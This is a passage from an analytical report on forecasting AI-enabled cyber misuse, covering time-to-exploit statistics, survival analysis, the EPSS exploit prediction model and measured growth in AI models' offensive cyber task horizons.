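Mandiant's mean has a further complication, because it combines zero-days with n-days. Of the exploited vulnerabilities it tracked, 62% were zero-days in 2021 and 2022, and 70% were in 2023, according to Information Security Buzz. Imagine that attackers always exploit n-days 60 days after the patch and zero-days 10 days before it:

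- with 38 n-days and 62 zero-days, the mean is (38 × 60 − 62 × 10) ÷ 100 = 16.6 days
- with 30 n-days and 70 zero-days, it is (30 × 60 − 70 × 10) ÷ 100 = 11 days

In this example, the mean falls by a third even though no attacker got faster. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* notes that attackers did also get faster with n-days, so the changing mix explains only part of the actual fall.

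The mean also depends on how quickly software makers release patches. If they took a week longer to patch every zero-day in the example, attackers would be exploiting those flaws 17 days before the patch, and the mean would drop from 11 days to about 6. A negative time to exploit is bad for defenders whatever its cause, but it is a poor measure of how quickly attackers work. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy avoid this problem by reporting positive and negative intervals separately.

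Recent years also look faster because their slow cases have not happened yet. Suppose attackers exploit ten of each year's flaws, always after 1, 2, 5, 30, 200, 400, 700, 900, 1,200 and 1,500 days. Researchers who look back after five years see all ten, with a median of 300 days. Researchers who look after one year see only the first five, with a median of 5 days. Comparing the two medians would make exploitation appear 60 times faster in the recent year, even though its speed had not changed.

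This is a serious problem for the Zero Day Clock. Flaws disclosed in 2025 were at most 546 days old when Mayoral-Vilches took the data. The median interval for 2018 is 771 days, so more than half of the 2018 intervals are longer than any that a 2025 flaw could have had.

The effect of unequal waiting time can be roughly estimated from the 2018 group, in which 19% of the exploits appeared within 24 hours. Excluding exploits that took longer than 546 days leaves less than half of the group and raises that share to at least 38%. The share for 2025 was 58%. If the 2025 flaws eventually have as many late exploits as the 2018 ones, unequal waiting time accounts for about half of the rise, and possibly more. Mayoral-Vilches cautions that the 2026 figures cover only part of a year, but the same difficulty affects 2025 and, to a lesser extent, 2024.

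Late exploitation is common. Rosendahl's *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026) reports that about a third of the vulnerabilities CISA added to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first nine months of 2026 dated from 2025 or earlier. Attackers also keep using a flaw long after the first attack. Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024) quotes an assessment by the Five Eyes intelligence partners that attackers have the most success with a vulnerability in the two years after its disclosure.

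### Counting the flaws nobody has exploited yet

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends and many of the patients are still alive. They can't record a date of death for the survivors, and dropping them would make the disease look far deadlier than it is. Researchers instead use survival analysis, a set of methods that treats an unfinished case as *censored*, meaning the event had not happened by the last observation.

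The standard estimate, named after Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier, gives the share of vulnerabilities that remain unexploited after time t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

The formula has one bracket for each age, up to t, at which attackers exploited at least one flaw. In each bracket, d is the number of flaws they exploited at that age, and n is the number that had reached that age, were still under observation and had not yet been exploited. A censored flaw counts in n for as long as researchers watched it, and is then dropped without being counted as safe or exploited.

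In a hypothetical set of 100 vulnerabilities, 50 are a year old and 50 are 30 days old. Attackers exploited two from each group in the first 30 days and three more of the older ones later in the year. So 96 of the 100 were unexploited after 30 days, and 45 of the 48 remaining older ones were still unexploited after a year. Multiplying these two shares gives 0.96 × 45/48 = 0.90, so by this estimate, attackers exploit about 10% of vulnerabilities in their first year.

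The 7% of flaws exploited so far understates the share that attackers will exploit within a year, because half of the 100 flaws have had only a month to be exploited. The survival estimate is that 40% of the flaws exploited within a year are exploited in the first 30 days, compared with 57% of the seven exploited so far.

The method assumes that newer flaws will be exploited at the same pace as older ones. If attackers have recently sped up, that assumption is false, and pooling the groups will hide the change. An analyst looking for a speed-up should draw a separate curve for each year and compare the curves only at ages that both groups have reached. A good test would be the share of all disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within 30 days. The Zero Day Clock publishes survival curves by year, but they include only flaws that already have an exploit. Every curve must therefore reach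 zero by the date of the data, and the recent ones must reach it sooner whether or not attackers have sped up.

Survival analysis can also handle catalog dates. If a catalog listed a flaw 298 days after disclosure, the analyst can record it as exploited by day 298 rather than on day 298, and the method spreads the likely date of exploitation over the period before the listing. Zero-days need separate treatment because the analysis counts time from disclosure, and they were exploited before then.

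With unexploited flaws included, the curve levels off at around 99% and never gets near 50%. Vulnerabilities in general therefore have no median time to exploit. It is more informative to split the estimate in two:

chance of exploitation by time t = π × G(t)

Here π is the share of flaws that attackers ever exploit, and G(t) is the share of those that they have exploited by time t. As a rough illustration, using Google's 0.23% for π and CrowdSec's 63% for G(one week) gives 0.0023 × 0.63, which means attackers exploit about one flaw in 690 within a week of disclosure. The 0.23% will grow as attackers exploit more of the 2026 flaws, and the two companies see different attacks, but the estimate at least covers all disclosed flaws rather than only the exploited ones.

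### Whether AI caused the fall

Most of the fall in exploitation times came too early for AI agents to have caused it. Mandiant's mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025, and 58 days of that drop had occurred by 2023. The Zero Day Clock's median had fallen from 771 days to 5.3 by the same year. Mayoral-Vilches dates the first agent to exploit real, recently disclosed vulnerabilities to April 2024. That agent, built on GPT-4, exploited 87% of 15 vulnerabilities with their published descriptions and 7% without them.

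Mayoral-Vilches accepts this, even in a paper arguing that AI agents have made the European Union's product security law obsolete. Much of the fall in exploitation times before 2024 has ordinary explanations: attackers used more zero-days, they exploited n-days faster, and there had been less time for slow exploitation of recent flaws to show up.

The evidence for 2025 supports the AI explanation hardly any better. According to Kutscher's summary, Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. According to Coker, CrowdStrike recorded a 42% rise in zero-day exploitation between 2024 and 2025, but its researchers thought both the rise and the 48-hour pattern predated the use of frontier AI in vulnerability research. The rise itself is uncertain. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google Threat Intelligence Group warns enterprise systems increasingly targeted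 by zero-day exploits* (2026), Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, below an earlier record of 100.

AI is a more plausible cause of some of the changes in 2026. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly average rose from about 11 to about 18. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, which implies that n-days more than doubled, from roughly three a month to between six and seven. Attackers using AI to turn patches and published code into exploits would produce this kind of pattern. Google's researchers suggest this explanation, but Markovic quotes them as saying only that it "is possible".

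A rival explanation is that attackers had more vulnerabilities to choose from. Monthly disclosures doubled between January and August 2026, and defenders using AI tools found some of the new flaws. Hacktron, an AI research agent, discovered one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and a group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of disclosure. Five more groups followed within the week. AI clearly added to the number of known vulnerabilities in that case, but Markovic's account does not show that the attackers used AI.

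Rosendahl's figures support the rival explanation. Disclosures rose by 105% in a year and additions to CISA's catalog rose by 37%, so additions per disclosure fell by about a third. The share of new vulnerabilities that CISA listed on the day of publication was 29%, up only two percentage points from 2025. If AI had made attackers much faster by September 2026, that share should have risen more.

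*High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that Rapid7 directly observed the use of AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026. The true share is probably higher, since an exploit written with a model's help may look the same as one written without it.

AI agents did not cause the collapse in exploitation times, but they may be responsible for part of the increase in exploited n-days during 2026. The published data don't show how large that part is. Time to exploitation is becoming a poor measure of AI's effect because the median has already reached zero and can hardly fall further. If AI is making exploitation easier, the main effect should be that attackers exploit more flaws and more groups exploit each one.

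### Using the record for an AI demonstration

An evaluator can use the same split for a crude demonstration, estimating separately the chance that anyone ever turns it into reliable misuse and how long that would take. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance is 30%, and that misuse would begin after either one month or three years, with equal probability. If misuse occurs, the average delay is about 18 months, although it would not begin near that time in either case. It would be more useful to tell defenders that there is a 15% chance of misuse within a month, a 30% chance within three years and a 70% chance of none.

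The fast figures also depend on when the count starts. CrowdStrike counts from when exploit code is already public, so the equivalent starting point for an AI capability is the day attackers can use a model that has it. An evaluator who counts from the day of the evaluation leaves out the delay before attackers get access and any time the capability still needs to become reliable.

Google's 0.23% should not be applied to new AI capabilities, which attackers could be much more likely to use. Attackers in 2026 could choose among some 60,000 new software flaws, most of them of little use, and models such as EPSS can partly predict which ones they will pick. There are far fewer new AI capabilities to choose from, and each may work against many targets. Estimating the likelihood of use from past cases would require a list of demonstrations that includes those that never led to misuse. A list drawn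 only from known misuse would repeat the error in Lagonsin's version of the 91% figure.

Most cases on such a list would be unfinished. If researchers demonstrated a capability six months ago and nobody has yet misused it, the evaluator should record it as censored at six months, meaning that no misuse had occurred by then. Counting it as a false alarm would understate the risk from AI demonstrations, and omitting it would make misuse seem to follow them sooner than it does.

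## What exploit prediction models offer a forecaster

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) cites research on hundreds of companies, which fixed on average about 15.5% of their open vulnerabilities in a month. Attackers use only a small share of known flaws, so this limited capacity can be enough if security teams can predict which ones. Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that each published vulnerability will be exploited. For someone forecasting AI misuse, EPSS is a rare example of public predictions about attackers' behaviour, with hundreds of thousands of forecasts that anyone can check later.

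### How EPSS produces a score

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed the first version of the model, which estimated the chance that attackers would exploit a vulnerability within twelve months of its disclosure. That version used only 16 variables so that it would fit in a spreadsheet, according to *Introducing EPSS v4* by Empirical Security, the company that now supports the model. A special interest group at FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, began issuing daily scores in January 2021.

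Members of the group found that a twelve-month forecast gave them little help in deciding what to patch this month, so version 2, in 2022, predicted only the next 30 days. It replaced the spreadsheet with a central machine-learning model of 1,164 variables. The new model was more accurate but, unlike the spreadsheet, could not score unpublished flaws. Version 3 followed in 2023 and version 4 in March 2025. Empirical Security (2026) announced version 5 on 13 May 2026, and FIRST began publishing its scores on 15 June.

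Jacobs and colleagues describe how they built version 3:

1. Four organisations with worldwide sensor networks supplied records of attempted exploitation. For each vulnerability, the researchers marked the days between July 2016 and December 2022 on which any sensor had reported an attempt.
2. They described each vulnerability with 1,477 variables, updating the ones that change from day to day.
3. They trained a model on a year of these records to estimate the chance of at least one reported attempt in the next 30 days. The model is a series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before it.
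4. They rerun the model daily, so a score can move as soon as someone publishes exploit code or adds a reference.

| Kind of input | Variables |
|---|---|
| Maker of the software | 1,096 |
| Type of weakness | 188 |
| Keywords in the description | 147 |
| References to the flaw, by type | 17 |
| Severity ratings | 15 |
| Security testing tools that check for the flaw | 4 |
| Published exploit code | 3 |
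| Appearance on selected lists, including CISA's catalog | 3 |
| Mentions on Twitter | 3 |
| Age of the flaw | 1 |

A group's size is a poor guide to its influence. The three exploit-code variables contribute more to the scores, on average, than any other group of variables. The most influential single variable is the number of references in the vulnerability's public record.

EPSS counts any recorded attempt as exploitation activity, whether or not the attempt worked or the target had the flaw. By this standard, attackers targeted 12,243 of 192,035 published vulnerabilities, or 6.4%. In Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's database, less than 1% have evidence of exploitation. The figures differ largely because a sensor can record a failed attempt that would never reach a catalog. An EPSS score of 10% therefore does not mean a 10% chance of a successful break-in, either in general or at a particular company.

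### Coverage, efficiency and calibration

Suppose a company has 1,000 vulnerabilities, and attackers will target 25 of them in the next 30 days. Its security team patches the 40 with the highest scores, and 20 of these are among the 25. The team's *coverage* is 20 out of 25, or 80%, and its *efficiency* is 20 out of 40, or 50%. If it patches 100 instead and catches 23, coverage rises to 92% but efficiency falls to 23%. Statisticians call these measures recall and precision.

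A common alternative is to patch every flaw that scores 7 or higher on CVSS, a ten-point severity scale. Empirical Security found that this would require patching 50.7% of all scored vulnerabilities, with 74.6% coverage and about 6% efficiency. With version 4 of EPSS, a team could get roughly the same coverage by patching 6% of vulnerabilities, with 47% efficiency.

Any such comparison depends on where the team draws the line. Jacobs and colleagues therefore also calculate the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average efficiency across all levels of coverage. A perfect ranking scores 1. A random ranking scores the share of flaws that attackers go after, because its efficiency is about equal to that share wherever the line falls. In the example, that share is 25 in 1,000, or 0.025.

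Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports results on a scale of this kind. On data from 4 May 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633, a 23% improvement. Random guessing would score about 0.025. A score of 0.633 doesn't mean that version 5 is right 63% of the time.

Version 3 had scored higher, at 0.779 on data from December 2022, but only scores on the same data can show which version is better. The tests used different months and different sets of vulnerabilities, and version 4 had widened the definition of exploitation activity to include detections of malware and attacks on individual computers. Conditions also change while a model stays fixed, and Empirical Security found that version 3 slowly lost some accuracy over the two years it was in use.

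The area under the curve measures only ranking. Halving every probability would leave it unchanged, although the forecasts would then be badly wrong. A forecaster also needs *calibration*, meaning that events forecast at 10% happen about 10% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues plotted version 3's forecasts against what happened and found a close match. They also report a Brier score of 0.0162. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

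The paper calls version 3's Brier score of 0.0162 very low, but low scores are easy to get when events are rare. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities that month, or about 4%. A forecaster who gave every vulnerability a 4% chance would have scored about 0.040. Version 3's score was about 60% lower, which is impressive, but less so than the raw figure suggests.

### Revising the estimate as evidence appears

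EPSS predicts what attackers will do. *Technical Report - Expected Exploitability* (Suciu, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) presents a metric, Expected Exploitability, that predicts an earlier step, whether anyone will develop a *functional exploit*. A functional exploit achieves everything the flaw makes possible, whereas many proofs of concept only crash the program. The metric starts as an estimate at disclosure and is revised whenever someone publishes a technical write-up or a proof of concept.

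The model was tested on 103,137 vulnerabilities, using information available a month after disclosure. When it was set to catch 60% of the vulnerabilities that had functional exploits, 86% of those it flagged had one, compared with 49% for the next-best method.

Most of the benefit of revising the scores came within ten days of disclosure. On the day of disclosure, a vulnerability with no known exploit ranked above 44% of the exploited ones, on average. Ten days later it ranked above only 14%, and the ranking improved little after that. About one in five of the later publications accounted for nearly all the change in the score.

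The existence of a proof of concept was a weak signal, because many never become functional exploits. The code's contents were much more informative. Using features such as the code's complexity, the model could identify half of the exploited vulnerabilities with 93% precision.

Even a sensible revision to a model's score can come too late. The score for the vulnerability CVE-2019-0604 was 0.03 until day 87, when a detailed write-up raised it to 0.22. Another write-up raised it to 0.78 on day 352. Evidence of exploitation had emerged on day 86, according to the researchers' table.

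Suciu and colleagues also had to account for exploits not yet reported. They left vulnerabilities from the most recent year out of the training data because exploits for many of them could still appear. In a separate test, they hid all evidence of exploits for one common type of web flaw. The model's precision at 80% coverage fell from 83% to 58% because it had learned to classify such flaws as safe. Precision recovered to 75% when they adjusted the training to allow for the missing evidence, which they could do only because they knew where it was missing.

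### Combining successive scores

An EPSS score covers 30 days, but many decisions need a longer view. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, combine a vulnerability's past scores to estimate the chance that someone has already been seen exploiting it. If the scores for successive 30-day periods are p₁ to pₙ, the combined probability is at least:

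1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

This extends the formula for repeated attempts to probabilities that change from one period to the next. Mell and Spring scale down the last score if its period is incomplete. They write "at least" because they consider EPSS scores too low for flaws that attackers have already used. In one of their examples, a WordPress plugin flaw never scored above 16% over 20 periods, but its combined probability was 70%.

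The same formula can estimate the chance that a flaw will be exploited over a future period. At a steady 5% per 30 days, the chance over twelve periods, or just under a year, is 1 − 0.95¹², about 46%. Adding the twelve scores would give 60%, which is too high because it counts a flaw exploited in three periods three times.

The 46% assumes that the periods are independent. It is too high if the 5% is an average over flaws with different chances of exploitation. If half the flaws have a 10% chance of exploitation in every period and half have none, the probability over twelve periods is half of 1 − 0.9¹², or about 36%.

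Months without exploitation are then evidence that a flaw is harmless. After twelve such months, the estimated chance of exploitation in the next period should fall from 5% to about 2%. A forecaster who keeps compounding the original 5% ignores that evidence.

Small calibration errors also grow over repeated periods. If the true chance is 2.5% per period instead of 5%, the chance over twelve periods is 26% instead of 46%. Mell and Spring recognise both dangers and acknowledge that their metric's margin of error is unknown because the data needed to test it are not public.

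### Objections and replies

EPSS is often criticised for relying on private data. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), outsiders do not know exactly what goes into a score, and the scores favour flaws that sensors commonly detect. Jacobs and colleagues concede much of this. Their sensors recognise only attacks they have been programmed to recognise, and detect attacks on internet-facing systems better than attacks on medical devices or industrial equipment. The sensors also can't separate researchers' probes from real attacks. Jacobs and colleagues reply that companies shared proprietary data so that the scores could be public, and that the data plausibly represent mass exploitation. That defence is reasonable for attacks on thousands of targets, but a spy's attack on one organisation may never reach a sensor.

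*FORGE* (2026) objects that EPSS uses the existence of exploit code as a primary input without checking that the code works. EPSS version 5 partly addresses this with a better classifier for recognising risky exploit code, but the classifier does not run the code.

A more serious criticism of EPSS is that scores are low until exploitation is under way. In *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) looked up earlier scores for all 1,226 vulnerabilities then in CISA's catalog. Only 19.9% had reached 0.5 in any monthly snapshot before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. The 19.9% figure may still overstate how well EPSS predicts exploitation, because attacks usually begin before the listing and some of the high scores may have come after the first attack.

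A calibrated model can still give most exploited flaws a low score. Suppose 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of being exploited and 100 flaws each have a 60% chance. We would expect attackers to exploit about 100 of the first group and 60 of the second. More than 60% of the exploited flaws would then have had a score of 1%, even though every probability was correct. Mell and Spring note that their own metric can likewise estimate how many low-probability flaws attackers will exploit, but not which ones. The missing scores occur because EPSS scores only published vulnerabilities, so it cannot warn of attacks that begin before publication.

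A fairer test counts how many exploited flaws a team would catch if it could check only a fixed number. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores vulnerabilities had 30 days after publication, selected the highest-scoring 5%, and counted how many of these CISA listed in the following 180 days.

| Published | Later listed by CISA | Caught by EPSS | Caught by CVSS | Expected from a random 5% |
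|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better than CVSS on the 2025 flaws. Its early 2026 result looks worse, but the sample is tiny. The 95% intervals for EPSS's coverage are roughly 26% to 55% for 2025 and 10% to 57% for early 2026, so coverage may not have declined. CVSS's one-flaw lead in early 2026 depended on the tie-breaking method, since 1,434 vulnerabilities shared the score at the cutoff. Both sets of EPSS scores came from version 4, so the test does not cover version 5. The test also counted CISA listings within 180 days, whereas EPSS predicts sensor detections within 30 days, and CISA listings are much rarer than sensor detections.

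The warning sometimes comes early. One vulnerability in the test scored 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 after 30 days. CISA listed it more than seven weeks after the second score, though attacks may have begun sooner.

New flaws are the hardest to score, because the references, discussion and exploit code that would show their importance do not exist yet. Martinuz and Ceravolo had to exclude 70 of the 2025 flaws from a one-week version of their test, because CISA had already listed them by then. Over the next 180 days, CISA listed only 60 more. EPSS placed 23 of those 60 in its top 5%, compared with 14 for CVSS, so a week of information was already useful. But a week was too long to wait for more than half of the listed flaws. Expected Exploitability needs about ten days to approach its best performance. By then, attackers have begun using most of the flaws in CrowdSec's records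 that they will ever exploit.

Forecasting from a single vulnerability's history is less promising. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) tried to predict how often individual flaws would turn up in public sources such as exploit databases, scanning tools and online discussions. Sightings tend to come in a burst and then fade. Given 10 to 15 days of data, a standard method for projecting trends sometimes predicted a negative number of sightings, and its uncertainty ranges often spanned several orders of magnitude. Such methods usually need 50 to 100 observations.

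Models designed for counts, which cannot go below zero, gave steadier results, especially with weekly totals. But when the researchers hid the later data for one flaw, the count model predicted more sightings than actually occurred. For very short records, they recommend a simple method such as a rolling average. EPSS largely avoids the problem by learning from many vulnerabilities at once instead of projecting a trend from a few days of activity on one.

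### What carries over to AI demonstrations

An evaluator can copy the form of an EPSS forecast, which gives the probability that a defined event will happen within a fixed period. A forecast such as "There is an 8% chance that an incident responder will publish a case of criminals using this within 90 days" can be shown to be wrong, unlike "Criminals may soon use this." The choice of event matters as much as the number, as EPSS's broad definition shows. For the same capability, forecasts of attempts, successful attacks and published reports could differ by a factor of ten or more.

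Suciu and colleagues predict the development of an exploit separately from its use. An evaluator can likewise give separate probabilities that an AI capability will become reliable and that attackers will adopt it. If the forecast of misuse proves wrong, the two probabilities help show whether the evaluator misjudged the technology or the attackers.

Published working code should raise both estimates, and so should the release of a tool that lets others repeat an AI demonstration. The evidence from software suggests looking beyond the announcement to how the tool has been used, because a tool that other people have run successfully on new targets is much stronger evidence than one that reproduces a single result for its developers. Revising the forecast when such a tool appears, as EPSS revises its scores every day, is better than waiting for the next scheduled review.

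The fitted models do not transfer to AI demonstrations. Version 3 of EPSS learned from 6.4 million observations of activity against 12,243 vulnerabilities, whereas only a handful of AI demonstrations have a known outcome. With fewer cases than variables, even the original 16-variable design could fit the past perfectly in many different ways, and each could give a different forecast for the next case. There is also no sensor network to detect AI misuse. Some uses leave no trace that distinguishes them from ordinary crime, and a forecaster who takes a lack of detected misuse as a sign of safety would repeat the error that Suciu and colleagues produced by hiding exploit evidence. An evaluator has to choose the important factors by judgement and say how uncertain their weights are.

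Scoring the forecasts is still worthwhile, but slow. If an evaluator gives ten separate demonstrations a 10% chance of misuse each and none is misused, the result is unremarkable, since it would happen 35% of the time if the forecasts were right and 11% of the time if the true chance were 20%. Distinguishing a 10% chance from a 20% chance with reasonable confidence would take around 80 forecasts. By comparison, EPSS gets more than 300,000 outcomes every month. Short forecasting periods help a little because each demonstration then produces several outcomes a year, but repeated forecasts about the same demonstration are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of forecasts about different ones.

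## Projecting when the capability will become reliable

No record of AI misuse compares with the data behind EPSS, but there are data on how long a capability takes to become reliable, which is one part of the delay between demonstration and threat. Researchers have tested many successive models on the same tasks. They often express the results as a *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. A time horizon can keep growing as long as there are harder tasks to measure it with, whereas the success rate on one test can't exceed 100%.

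### How researchers estimate a time horizon

The method comes from METR, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, mainly in software engineering, and had skilled professionals do most of them against the clock. The shortest tasks took about a second and the longest 30 hours. A task's length was the geometric mean of the successful professionals' times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow person. For 21 tasks without usable human times, the researchers estimated the length. They then gave each model about eight attempts at each task and fitted a curve to the results:

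p = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)ᵝ]

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting p to 80% gives an 80% horizon of h ÷ 4^(1/β). In this study, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3 (2025) had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

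A model's 50% time horizon mostly shows what share of tasks of a given length it can do, and is less informative about how consistently it does any one of them. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data for 26 models and found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all successes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the attempts had been independent.

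### From occasional to dependable success

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) helps estimate how far a model that completes attacks of a certain length half the time is from completing them 80% of the time. It inferred each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then used METR's timed tasks to convert difficulty into the time a human would need. It estimated that the best models of late 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take humans about two hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 40 minutes, a third as long.

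If both horizons double every D months, the delay between the two levels of success on tasks of the same length is:

delay = D × log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon)

Closing a threefold gap takes about 1.6 doublings. At the six-month doubling time that Liu and colleagues estimated, the delay would be about nine and a half months.

A simple theory predicts the same ratio. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers whether a model has a constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human. If so, its chance of success would fall exponentially with task length, and its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon would be only about a seventieth of its 50% horizon, so going from 80% to 99% reliability on tasks of the same length would take another 4.5 doublings of the horizon. An attacker who needs near certainty might have to wait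 much longer than one who is content with 80%. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon well, because that would take many more short, carefully checked tasks.

Other measurements put the two horizons further apart. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. In a March analysis of its own methods, METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. The table applies the delay formula to the two doubling times AISI has published for cyber tasks.

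| 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Delay if the horizon doubles every 4.7 months | Delay if it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 7 months | 13 months |
| 5 | 2.3 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 16 months | 27 months |

The choice of curve accounts for some of these differences. Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks, and METR's curve could fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which widens the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. When METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell to nine hours even though the altered results were strictly better. The ratio between them dropped from about ten to between four and five, which would shorten the estimated delay by more than a third.

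The formula also assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days for the 50% horizon and 204 days for the 80% horizon, which supports the assumption over the long run. It can fail for individual models, as when Liu and colleagues placed o3 below the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the 80% level.

Reliability on a single demonstrated attack can change much more abruptly than the table suggests. The published results for OpenAI's models on Zero Energy go from no success to complete success, with nothing in between. The delays in the table are better estimates of when models will handle most attacks of a given length.

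### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI measures cyber horizons on self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit weaknesses, using skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code). It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, it estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

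Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, applied METR's method to 291 offensive cyber tasks with the help of ten security professionals. Lyptus estimated that models' 50% horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The best models it tested had a 50% horizon of about three hours.

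AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon on software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. METR's own estimates use the 50% horizon. In a January update that enlarged the task set to 228, METR (2026) reported that this horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

| Estimate | Tasks | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
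| AISI, November 2025 | Cyber | 50% and 80% | Up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Cyber | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research | Cyber | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |
| AISI, from METR's data | Software | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.2 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | Since 2019 | 6.5 months |
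| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Software | 50% | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |

In both cyber and software, estimates that use a later start date show faster progress. Progress probably sped up when reasoning models arrived, but a shorter period includes fewer leading models, so the estimate is less certain. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old tasks and 131 days with its new ones.

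Horizons from different studies should not be combined into one trend. Peters (2025), whose work led to the formation of Lyptus, found a 50% cyber horizon of six minutes for the best models in mid-2025. Going from six minutes to Lyptus's three hours within a year would imply a doubling time of about two months, but the two studies used different tasks and testing conditions. Using one consistent method, Peters estimated a doubling time of about five months.

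### A projection and how it turned out

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released on 29 September 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes on AISI's cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per task. How long should it have taken for a model to reach a horizon of eight hours?

Eight hours is 30 times as long as 16 minutes, or about 4.9 doublings (log₂ 30). If each doubling takes eight months, that is 39 months, which would put the eight-hour model at the end of 2028. If each takes 4.7 months, the total is 23 months, which would put it in August 2027.

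Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. By May, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5's release, AISI had found that Mythos Preview solved all six tasks estimated to take over eight hours, on every attempt and under the same token limit. The faster projection was more than three times as long as the actual time, and the slower one more than five times as long.

Part of the error comes from starting with Sonnet 4.5, which trailed the best models of its time. On METR's original software tasks, its 50% horizon was 122 minutes, against 138 for GPT-5, and the gap in hacking could have been wider. But a doubling time of 4.7 months would have produced an eight-hour horizon in seven months only if the best model in September 2025 had an 80% horizon of nearly three hours, more than ten times Sonnet 4.5's.

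Six tasks is also a very small sample, and it is safest to count each task once because repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. The interval formula used earlier then gives a range of 61% to 100% for Mythos Preview's true success rate on long tasks, so its 80% horizon could have been shorter than eight hours. AISI also had only a few measurements of how long these tasks take humans, and the estimates could be too long. If the model's true horizon was four hours, the faster projection falls to about 18 months, which is still much too long.

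Some doublings may be easier than others. METR assumed that a task's difficulty for a model rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that software tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls within that range. If cyber tasks follow the same pattern, the projection should start from about 30 minutes, and the faster projection becomes 19 months.

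Even if all of these corrections apply to some degree, they leave most of the surprise unexplained. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded its trends, though it could not tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

### Why the trend was too slow

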